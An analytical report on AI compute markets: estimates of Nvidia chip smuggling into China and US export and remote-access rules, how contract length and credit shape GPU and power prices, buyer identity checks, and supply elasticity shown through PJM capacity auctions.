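
Buying chips legally was expensive for China even when it was allowed. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction. That was about 220,000 H100-equivalents at $82,000 each, when an actual H100 cost perhaps $30,000. The comparison understates the H20's value a little, because the chip has plenty of fast memory and is better at running models than its TPP suggests.

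### The H200 needed two governments' permission

In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. A rule published in the Federal Register in January capped shipments to China and Macau at half of those to US customers and required buyers to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely. The US also charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which had to pass through the country on their way to China.

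Sales were slow to follow. A US official said on February 24, 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible, although the US had licensed more buyers. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, eight months after Trump's announcement. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's US license reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

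By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October. She said it was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

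These figures are hard to reconcile. At around $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 H200s, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high. If 600,000 is right, Beijing was holding back nearly as much computing power as smugglers had brought in over the previous two years.

### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. That would be a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. Epoch is 90 percent confident that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, so it leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

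Epoch calculates the total in two ways, from separate kinds of evidence. The first counts **diversion**, meaning chips that left the legitimate supply chain. Court documents and journalists' investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of these: servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro (about 141,000) and chips imported by Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company (about 111,000).

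Epoch reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then increases it to allow for smuggling that nobody detected. A rough version of the calculation goes like this:

1. Suppose three-quarters of the Super Micro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. Adding about 30,000 from smaller cases gives roughly 190,000.
2. Epoch's middle assumption is that reports are 80 percent accurate, which leaves about 152,000.
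3. Its middle assumption for detection is 25 percent. Dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000.

Epoch's own median for this method is 530,000. The detection rate affects the estimate most and is the hardest input to know. Epoch uses a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the authorities and the press had found half of the smuggling instead of a quarter, the estimate would fall by half.

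The other method uses resale evidence from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For example, 75 vendors each selling 1,600 chips a year would sell 120,000 in total. Epoch then raises the total because it assumes that about 18 percent of smuggled chips reach their users without going through a vendor. Journalists found between 70 and 100 vendors in 2024, but annual sales per vendor range from a few hundred chips to many thousands. This method's median estimate is 700,000.

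Epoch handles this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the total many times, each time picking a random value for every uncertain input. Epoch then averages the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion method because court cases provide firmer numbers.

The combined median, 660,000, is closer to the resale figure because both methods sometimes produce very high totals. Suppose each of two methods is equally likely to give 100, 200 or 900. The median of each is 200, but if you average one result from each, the median of the nine possible averages is 500. Averaging also makes very low totals rarer, so the lower limit of Epoch's combined range, 290,000, is less secure than it looks. It is higher than the lower limit of either method alone (180,000 for diversion and 230,000 for resale).

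### Other estimates of the same trade

Epoch compares its results with two earlier estimates, one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
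| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. Epoch's totals are higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved newer, faster chips. Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found much smaller sums in public records. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025 were worth about $13.4 million. Together, these come to less than 1 percent of the value of the Super Micro case. But C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly, and it considers its totals almost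 certainly too low. Its findings are more useful for showing who gets the chips. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry.

C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Not all of that hardware was smuggled. Megaspeed is on record as importing at least 136,000 GPUs, and Nvidia located about 86,000 of them at its sites, so Epoch counts only the other 50,000 as missing. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is running a criminal investigation. Singapore and Malaysia have also made inquiries.

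SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure than Epoch's. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about a million chips if they were all H100s, or the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s if they were all GB300s. The figure may cover much of 2026, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch's.

Nanos and colleagues support this claim with trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Some difference is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. Ordinary servers that travel through a third country also add to the gap. The average price of servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia, $350,000 to $450,000, is stronger evidence. At $52,000 per Blackwell GPU, an eight-GPU server costs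 about $416,000. Nanos and colleagues go too far in calling the public data infallible, but that price is hard to explain with ordinary servers.

### The price and risk of a smuggled chip

Epoch reports that restricted chips can resell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. It gives both prices in only two cases. One broker resold about $50 million of chips for $103 million, a premium of 106 percent, and another resold $180 million of chips for $230 million, a premium of 28 percent. In July 2025 the Financial Times found servers with eight B200s selling in China for about 50 percent more than in the United States.

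Buyers of smuggled chips also get less for their money. Nvidia doesn't service, support or repair these chips, and a cluster with thousands of GPUs has failures every day. Small repair shops in Shenzhen have taken over some of this work, but they can't supply new parts as Nvidia can. A buyer may need to keep spare servers, which adds to the real premium.

Unlicensed chips came quickly when they were available. Prosecutors allege that B200s were already leaving for China in April 2025, only months after Nvidia began selling them in quantity. By contrast, the first licensed H200s arrived in China more than two years after Nvidia started shipping that chip in 2024.

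Sellers bear most of the legal risk. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Epoch estimates that the servers held 80,000 chips. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that $510 million worth of the servers reached China in April and May 2025, which would be about 16,000 chips.

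One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Willful violations of export controls carry up to 20 years in prison. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges.

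The alleged scheme began around October 2023 and had run for well over two years when prosecutors announced the charges, long enough for a seller to make a great deal of money. But the case also shows how much of the supply can depend on a few people. If all 80,000 chips reached China, they made up about a fifth of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling.

### May a Chinese company rent chips abroad?

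Until November 2026, US export controls generally let companies rent remote access to chips they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company barred from buying Nvidia's B200 chips could therefore train a model on thousands of them in Malaysia.

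A rule that took effect on November 19 closed most of this route. Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips anywhere abroad if they know a data center will use them to give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or 330 B200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centers connected to work as one are counted together.

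Small rentals remain legal under this rule. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the limit of 760 H100s costs about $1.5 million a month, so a Chinese startup could still rent 500 H100s for about $1 million a month. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is about 13 times the limit. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a data center has to add all its Chinese customers together, which would reduce how many GPUs each one could rent.

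Data centers already over the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or face possible restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad.

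The rule affects buyers outside China too. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer's headquarters are in the United States. A Malaysian company with no Chinese customers may therefore have to wait for a license that a US-headquartered company in Malaysia doesn't need.

In immediate response, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

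BIS could still change the rule after public comments close in January, and a later administration could withdraw it. The House has passed a bill that would write control over remote access into law, but the Senate has not. Senators have also proposed letting Congress review chip licenses and requiring the Commerce Department to track where chips go.

### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls can point to China's small share of the world's computing power. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's total at the end of 2025, it had about 2 million, or 9 percent of the world's stock, including smuggled chips. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and the other restricted countries had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue. If China had kept a similar share, it would have owned at least twice as much computing power. The comparison is rough because demand elsewhere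 also grew very quickly, but it suggests that the controls had a large effect despite the smuggling.

Critics reply that ownership is the wrong measure, because a model trained in Malaysia is just as capable as one trained in Shanghai. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers abroad, but it doesn't describe the evidence. It also cites a more persuasive forecast from the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of data center revenue in a year. At Nvidia's prices per gigawatt, that is 1.1 to 2.5 gigawatts of chips. If the forecast is even roughly right, the earlier rules left a very large gap.

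Another objection is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who can't buy from Nvidia. Jensen Huang has long argued that the US should not concede the Chinese market, though Nvidia gains from selling there. Beijing's refusal of the H200s supports part of the argument, because a government that expected to depend on Nvidia indefinitely would probably have let them in. But it also gives reason to doubt that looser US rules would now win the market back. For the next few years, the result depends on whether Chinese factories can make enough good chips, and they can't buy the EUV machines that TSMC uses.

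### A ban, a tax or a delay

The effect of export controls on a Chinese buyer depends mostly on the size of the order. A buyer who needs a few hundred GPUs can rent them abroad at about the normal price, if a provider will accept the order.

Export controls have made 10,000 Blackwell GPUs much more expensive to buy, but not impossible. The order would normally cost about $520 million. At one and a half to two times that price, smuggled chips would cost $780 million to $1.04 billion and come without Nvidia's support. Smugglers have moved that many chips before, but the buyer has to rely on suppliers who may be arrested before they deliver. Until November, most companies had little reason to pay the premium because they could rent chips abroad. If BIS enforces the new rule, more of them will have to pay the premium, use Chinese chips or do without.

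For the largest orders, the controls come close to a ban. An order for 200,000 GB300s is about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or three-quarters of what Epoch estimates smugglers brought into China in two years. A Chinese company with the $10 billion and the electricity for such an order could still find no one able to deliver the chips.

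## What must a buyer offer besides money?

Agreeing to the price is rarely enough to secure a large amount of computing power, even for an American company that can legally buy the chips export controls keep from a Chinese one. Sellers usually want the buyer to commit for years and to show that it can pay for the whole term. In 2026, buyers who committed for only a few months paid at least twice as much per megawatt as a buyer who signed for five years. Electricity suppliers set similar conditions. For larger purchases, sellers and banks also ask who the buyer is and where its money came from.

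### Why sellers want a long contract

Most sellers of large capacity build with borrowed money and spend it long before any rent comes in. In an extreme case, IREN, a bitcoin miner that has moved into renting out GPUs, planned to spend $25–30 billion in the fiscal year ending in June 2027, according to The Block's *IREN's $25 billion-$30 billion AI buildout may have 'spooked' investors, Bernstein says* (2026). Its cloud revenue the year before was $129 million.

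One of IREN's projects is a 200-megawatt data center for Microsoft. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of company filings, puts the cost at $43–45 million per megawatt, including $29 million for the GPU servers.

Suppose a seller spends $45 million on one megawatt. One customer offers to rent it for six months at $40 million a year. That brings in $20 million, leaving the seller to recover $25 million from later customers at whatever rents they will pay for older chips. Another customer offers $10 million a year for five years, or $50 million in total. The first customer pays four times as much per month, but a lender may still prefer the second offer because repayment then depends on one company keeping its promise rather than on future rents.

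The lender therefore cares about the customer's credit as well as the seller's. IREN borrowed $3.6 billion at 6.0 percent for the Microsoft project, or about 7.1 percent with fees. It paid 9.0 percent on a $2.4 billion loan for GPUs that it will rent to customers without investment-grade credit ratings, which indicate a low risk of default. Microsoft also paid part of its bill in advance. That payment and the $3.6 billion loan covered 96 percent of the GPUs' $5.8 billion cost, so IREN had to find only about $230 million elsewhere.

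Lenders to CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, show the same preference. Some of the company's bonds were yielding more than 16 percent in November, according to Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*. Its finance chief said it would not issue more unsecured debt at such yields and would instead borrow against a set of customer contracts. Earlier in the fall, lenders had accepted 9.12 percent on a loan backed by payments that customers had already agreed to make, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* Part of the difference in rates reflects the market's decline between the two dates.

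### Price by length of contract

Cape Fear Advisors collected prices for several lengths of commitment, in millions of dollars per megawatt-year (one megawatt of capacity used for a year). Gross power includes the power for cooling and other equipment as well as IT power, which is the power that reaches the computers.

| Commitment | Seller and buyer | Price | Power measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | CoreWeave, various buyers | About 40 | Unclear |
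| 90 days' notice, after an initial period | SpaceX to Anthropic and Google | 22–50 (HSBC estimate) | Unclear |
| 3 years | IREN, recent buyers | Over 20 | IT |
| 5 years | IREN to Nvidia | 18.2–18.7 | IT |
| 5 years or more | Nscale, average | 13.45 | Unclear |
| 5 years | IREN to Microsoft | 9.7 | IT |

At face value, CoreWeave's short-term price is twice IREN's three-year price and 4.1 times what Microsoft pays. The difference is larger if CoreWeave measures gross power. IREN has about 1.6 megawatts of gross power for each megawatt of IT power, so Microsoft pays $6.1 million per gross megawatt, less than a sixth of CoreWeave's price.

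But the prices were set under different market conditions. Microsoft signed in November 2025, when GPU rents were near their lowest. CoreWeave's figure is for contracts signed between July and September 2026, after Gerut (2026) reported in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* that the company had almost nothing left to rent in the near term. CoreWeave raised prices by about 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later that quarter. Without those increases, the $40 million figure would have been about $29 million.

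IREN's contract with Nvidia is a better comparison. Nvidia agreed to pay $3.4 billion over five years for capacity in 60 megawatts of IREN's data centers, according to a May release from IREN (2026). Per megawatt, that is nearly twice Microsoft's price. Both contracts are with IREN and last five years, so the difference must come from the date, the chips, the buyer or other terms. For example, Nvidia received rights to buy IREN shares, which IREN valued at $793 million.

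Nvidia's price is only slightly below IREN's three-year price. It is a little under half of CoreWeave's short-term price if CoreWeave measures IT power, and less than a third if it measures gross power. So in 2026 a short commitment probably cost 2 to 3.5 times as much as a long one. There are exceptions, such as a CoreWeave customer that renewed its older A100s for three years at about the usual one-year price.

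Cheaper loans explain little of Microsoft's low price. The $3.6 billion loan comes to $18 million per megawatt, so borrowing at 6 percent instead of 9 saves about half a million dollars per megawatt-year, while Microsoft pays at least $10 million less than IREN's three-year customers. Most of that gap must reflect the rise in rents and the risk sellers take when a contract ends before they have recovered their costs.

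IREN took on a different risk with Microsoft. Over five years Microsoft will pay $48.3 million per megawatt, only $3–5 million more than the project cost to build. Electricity alone could use up most of that margin, so IREN's profit depends largely on what the building and the old GPUs are worth afterwards.

### SpaceX's 90-day exit

A contract's stated length can also overstate how long the parties are committed. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic and Google run until 2029, but after an initial period either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month would total $45 billion over three years, but after the initial period SpaceX can count on only three months of them, or $3.75 billion.

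Anthropic can leave if it finds cheaper machines, but SpaceX can also take back computing power that Anthropic needs. SpaceX can accept this arrangement more easily than most sellers because it could use the machines for Grok if a customer left.

Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic pays about $5.27 per GPU-hour and Google $11.46. Much of the difference is probably due to the many older chips in Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents.

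Microsoft's standard purchase terms would have allowed it to cancel at any time, for any reason. IREN and Microsoft agreed that this clause would not apply to their contract. Without that change, IREN would have had much more trouble getting its loan.

### How buyers make a promise credible

A customer can reassure a seller by signing a take-or-pay contract, which commits it to pay for the agreed capacity even if that capacity goes unused. CoreWeave reported in its 2025 share prospectus that such contracts provided 96 percent of its 2024 revenue.

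A take-or-pay contract protects the seller only if the customer can pay, so sellers often ask for money in advance as well. In the quarter ending in September 2026, CoreWeave's balance of customer prepayments grew by $2.1 billion, more than its operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). CoreWeave expected another $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months.

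IREN asked Microsoft to prepay about a third of the cost of its GPUs, but IREN's recent customers have had to advance 45 to 55 percent. For 10,000 Blackwell GPUs at $520 million, that raises the advance from about $173 million to about $260 million. A customer that pays early is in effect lending money to the seller. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, for example, customers who had prepaid might have to wait for repayment alongside its other creditors.

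Borrowers can also pledge collateral, property that the lender may take if the borrower doesn't repay. In 2023 CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion from lenders led by Magnetar and Blackstone and pledged its H100 GPUs. GPUs are awkward collateral because newer chips reduce their value and a lender would probably have to sell them when demand was weak.

In August 2026 Nvidia announced preliminary agreements with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time, according to Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reports that banks and investors valued the chips less highly than Nvidia did. Some recent evidence supports Nvidia, as CoreWeave said its older GPUs rented for 30 to 50 percent more in the third quarter than in the second. But rents rose during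 a shortage, and a lender has to consider what the chips would fetch in a glut.

A buyer with weak credit may need someone else to guarantee its payments. In August 2025 a small cloud company, Fluidstack, agreed to rent data center space from the bitcoin miner TeraWulf for ten years. Google promised to cover $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's obligations, which helped TeraWulf borrow for construction. In return, Google received the right to about 8 percent of TeraWulf's shares.

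### Lenders pulled back in late 2026

Financing became much harder to get in the fall. Companies issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited in Mills's *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (2026). A few very large deals can swing monthly totals, but some banks had also become reluctant to lend even with a guarantee from Anthropic or Google, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). Many already had large AI loans on their books.

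Weaker borrowers suffered most. A bond's spread is the extra interest it pays over a very safe bond, measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) relays a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds over the three months to early December:

| Borrower | Median rise in spread, in basis points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
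| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Data center projects | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |

Suppose the company with the 100-megawatt data center borrows $3 billion of its $3.7 billion cost. An extra 118 basis points of interest adds $35 million a year, which is manageable for a site that could earn $1.26 billion a year in rent at $3 per GPU-hour. Borrowing at 16 percent instead of 6 would add $300 million a year, almost a quarter of that rent. Few companies would start a project on those terms, and CoreWeave has declined to.

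Some borrowers could not get the financing they had planned. The neocloud Nebius gave up on a bond sale in October, though Citigroup lent it $3.5 billion secured on the company's assets. Meanwhile, Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to increase their borrowing from $250 billion in fiscal 2026 to $420 billion in 2027.

This also affects companies that only want to rent. Reuters found that lenders were studying the conditions under which big customers could reduce or cancel their commitments. A seller that depends on those lenders will find it harder to offer a 90-day exit like SpaceX's. But flexible terms can still be financed. CoreWeave, for example, obtained a $2.6 billion loan that it designed for shorter contracts.

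### Electricity suppliers ask for similar promises

A developer of a new power plant has the same problem as IREN, since it must borrow years before it can sell any electricity. A power purchase agreement solves this by committing a buyer to take the plant's output at an agreed price, typically for 10 to 20 years. In 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year agreement for the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The owner, Constellation, then committed about $1.6 billion to restarting it. A startup offering the same price could not have given Constellation as much confidence that it would still be paying in the 2040s.

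Utilities take a similar risk when they build lines and substations for a data center. If the data center never opens, other customers may have to pay for that equipment. Many utilities have therefore written tariffs for large loads that require long contracts, minimum payments and deposits. They often waive or reduce the deposit for companies with strong credit ratings.

AEP Ohio, for example, stopped accepting new data center loads in and around Columbus in 2023 because the grid could not support all the requests. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved a tariff for new data centers larger than 25 megawatts. They must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period of up to four years. They must also show that they can afford this, and they must pay an exit fee if they cancel.

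Under these terms, a developer that requested 300 megawatts would eventually pay delivery charges on at least 255, even if it used only 100. The minimum excludes the cost of the electricity itself, which AEP Ohio's customers buy from other suppliers.

Before the tariff, developers had asked AEP Ohio for more than 30 gigawatts. A few months after the regulator approved the tariff, requests were down to about 13 gigawatts. Developers evidently dropped many speculative projects once they had to commit to them. But some may have moved real projects to another utility, and others may have had sound plans but lacked the credit to back them. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected that the tariff singled out data centers when factories can use just as much power.

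Texas has tried to discourage duplicate requests more directly. A 2025 law requires users of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for a study and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. The fee is trivial for a serious developer, so the disclosure probably matters more.

### Identity and source of funds

Full payment in advance removes the risk that a buyer won't pay, but the seller may still break the law by accepting the money. Buyers usually have to answer more demanding questions for larger purchases.

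| Purchase | What the buyer typically has to show |
|---|---|
| One GPU for a few hours | An email address, often a phone number, and a working card |
| 500 GPUs for a month, about $1 million | A registered company, a person authorized to sign, and a bank account in the company's name |
| 10,000 GPUs for a year, about $240 million | The company's owners, its accounts, the intended use, and a large prepayment |
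| A new site for five years, several billion dollars | All of this, plus a strong credit rating or a guarantor whom lenders accept |

Some small providers also accept cryptocurrency. They may ask fewer questions, but they can seldom supply thousands of linked GPUs.

US sanctions forbid Americans to do business with listed people and companies, and with any company in which listed parties together own half or more. A seller can face civil penalties even if it didn't know the buyer was covered, so it has reason to check who owns a company before selling to it. Banks also generally have to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a corporate customer, and they report suspicious transfers to the government.

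It is also a US crime to knowingly accept a bank payment of more than $10,000 that comes from serious crime. Courts can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, so a seller that receives $100 million from a new company with no business, investors or lender can't safely ignore where the money came from.

Cloud companies have faced fewer identity rules than banks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making US providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained very capable models, but it had not adopted the rule by late 2025. The November 2026 restrictions on remote access have a narrower purpose. They depend on what a supplier knows about the chips' Chinese users, so data centers have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Under export law, a supplier who is aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. Government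 guidance from 2025 already recommended checking when a customer was incorporated and who owned it.

### The same billion dollars in different hands

Suppose three buyers each have $1 billion to spend on computing power.

- **A company with Microsoft's credit** advances a third of the cost of the GPUs, about $9.7 million per megawatt. It secures 103 megawatts for five years and still owes about $4 billion.
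- **A known startup without an investment-grade rating** advances half, or $14.5 million per megawatt. It secures 69 megawatts for three years and owes just over $3 billion.
- **An unknown company** has to pay everything in advance and can sign only a short contract. At $40 million per megawatt-year, it gets 25 megawatts for one year and owes nothing.

The comparison makes the company with Microsoft's credit look better off than it would be, because it would have to pay more today than Microsoft did in 2025. But the known buyers' main advantage is being able to pay most of the bill later, perhaps from what the machines earn, whereas the unknown company can spend only the money it already has.

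If the unknown company can't show where its money came from, it may not get even 25 megawatts. Hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that about 28 percent had become untraceable and 4 percent was frozen. Investigators could still trace the other 68 percent, so any bank or cloud company that accepted those funds risked having to surrender them.

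The checks sometimes fail. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company now under investigation, bought Nvidia hardware for years. It had a registered business, data centers and suppliers willing to deal with it. A new company with only cash would have to build these up or rely on a partner that already has them. A partner that lends its name also takes on the legal risk and will expect to be paid for it.

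## How much does supply grow when the price rises?

A newcomer that spends $1 billion on computing power barely affects anyone else. If forty newcomers each spent that much in the same month, much of their money would go toward outbidding existing customers. The amount of new capacity they created would depend on supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied changes when the price changes by one percent.

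### Calculating supply elasticity

The basic formula is

elasticity = percentage change in quantity supplied / percentage change in price.

If the price of bricks rises 10 percent and brickmakers produce 5 percent more, the elasticity is 0.5. An elasticity of zero means that a higher price brings no extra supply.

Percentages are awkward for large changes because a price that doubles rises 100 percent but falls only 50 percent when it returns to its original level. Economists therefore use logarithms. If the price goes from *P*₁ to *P*₂ and the quantity from *Q*₁ to *Q*₂, the elasticity is ln(*Q*₂/*Q*₁) / ln(*P*₂/*P*₁).

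On a busy Saturday, the van depot from the first section charges $90 instead of $60 but still has only six vans, so its supply elasticity that day is zero. If Saturdays stay that profitable and the depot owns nine vans a year later, price and quantity have both risen by half, so the elasticity is 1.

Electricity supply also responds more to price when producers have longer to adjust. Within hours, a grid operator can only call on existing plants. Within a year or two, owners can postpone retiring a plant or get a little more output from an old one. New plants take longer still, so an elasticity means little without the period it covers.

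### One buyer and all buyers

Suppose a market has 100,000 identical GPUs. Customers rent all of them at $3 an hour, and rent about 0.5 percent fewer when the price rises 1 percent.

A new company wants to rent 100 GPUs in a market that has 100,000. The rent has to rise by only 0.2 percent, to just over $3, for other customers to give up that many. The company can reasonably treat $3 as a fixed price at which it can rent as many GPUs as it wants. But the total number of GPUs hasn't changed, so the other customers now have 100 fewer.

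Now suppose that every customer wants 20 percent more GPUs at the old price. Any one of them could get the extra machines, but there aren't enough for everyone, so the rent rises 44 percent, to $4.32, before they give up on expanding. Together they now pay $432,000 an hour instead of $300,000 for the same machines.

The result is better for buyers if supply can grow:

| Supply elasticity | Rent after everyone wants 20 percent more | GPUs in the market | Share of a newcomer's GPUs taken from others |
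|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.32 | 100,000 | 100 percent |
| 0.5 | $3.60 | 109,500 | 50 percent |
| 2 | $3.23 | 115,700 | 20 percent |

The last column is *d* / (*s* + *d*), where *s* is the supply elasticity and *d* is the demand elasticity as a positive number, here 0.5. Unless machines are standing idle, one buyer's extra compute comes mostly from what other buyers would have used, until factories can produce more.

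### PJM's capacity auctions

The grid operator PJM pays power plants for their electricity and, separately, for promising to be available. It buys these promises, called capacity, in an auction for each delivery year, which runs from June to May. A plant's accredited capacity is what PJM expects it to deliver when the grid is under most strain, and is usually less than its full output. At $325 per megawatt-day, a plant with 100 megawatts of accredited capacity earns $11.9 million a year before it sells any electricity.

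PJM's *2024/2025 RPM Base Residual Auction Results* put the price of capacity at $28.92 per megawatt-day. The price for the following delivery year was more than nine times as high, according to PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024), and prices have hit a cap in every auction since.

| Delivery year | Notice before the year began | Price per megawatt-day | New plants and upgrades (accredited MW) | Total installed capacity (MW) | Reserve margin compared with target |
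|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 17 months | $28.92 | 502 | 202,377 | 5.7 points above |
| 2025/26 | 10 months | $269.92 | 864 | 195,853 | 0.7 above |
| 2026/27 | 10 months | $329.17 (cap) | 2,669 | 196,650 | 0.2 below |
| 2027/28 | 18 months | $333.44 (cap) | 774 | 200,994 | 5.2 below |
| 2028/29 | 23 months | $325.00 (cap) | 525 | 202,288 | 5.3 below |

The reserve margin is the capacity PJM has beyond forecast peak demand, as a percentage of that demand. In the latest auction, in July 2026, PJM fell 6,831 megawatts, or about 4 percent, short of its requirement. The shortfall leaves less spare capacity when plants break down, though it doesn't make blackouts certain.

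Over these auctions, PJM raised its forecast of peak demand by about 15,300 megawatts. Installed capacity fell in the first year and then recovered, ending 88 megawatts below where it started.

PJM agreed the cap with the governors of its 13 states and with FERC (PJM, 2026). Lifting it for the July auction would barely have reduced the shortage, according to a simulation in PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Without the cap, the price rises to $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago, and the value of the capacity PJM buys goes up by $13.3 billion. But PJM gets only 77 megawatts more, because it had already bought almost everything on offer. PJM accepts in its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) that a cap can still reduce investment.

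Nearly all of the extra $13.3 billion would have gone to plants that had already agreed to sell for less. But the simulation keeps every seller's offer the same, so we can't use it to estimate how many plants developers would have proposed if they had expected higher prices to last for years.

Other customers also pay when data centers raise the price. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost to data centers, and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Some of that demand may never appear, and the monitor and state consumer advocates have asked PJM to postpone its next auction, due on December 9, until it removes doubtful data centers from its demand forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

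### What elasticity do the auctions imply?

The price rose to 11.2 times its 2024/25 level by 2028/29, but installed capacity did not grow, so the simplest estimate of the supply elasticity is zero.

That is slightly unfair, because capacity had already fallen by 6,500 megawatts before the first high price. Owners had decided to retire many of those plants while capacity was cheap. Measured from the 2025/26 low, capacity grew 3.3 percent, and the elasticity is

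ln(202,288 / 195,853) / ln(325 / 28.92) = 0.032 / 2.42 = 0.013.

At that elasticity, doubling the price would increase capacity by about 0.9 percent. The simulation without a cap implies an even lower elasticity, around 0.001, for a higher price on the day of the auction.

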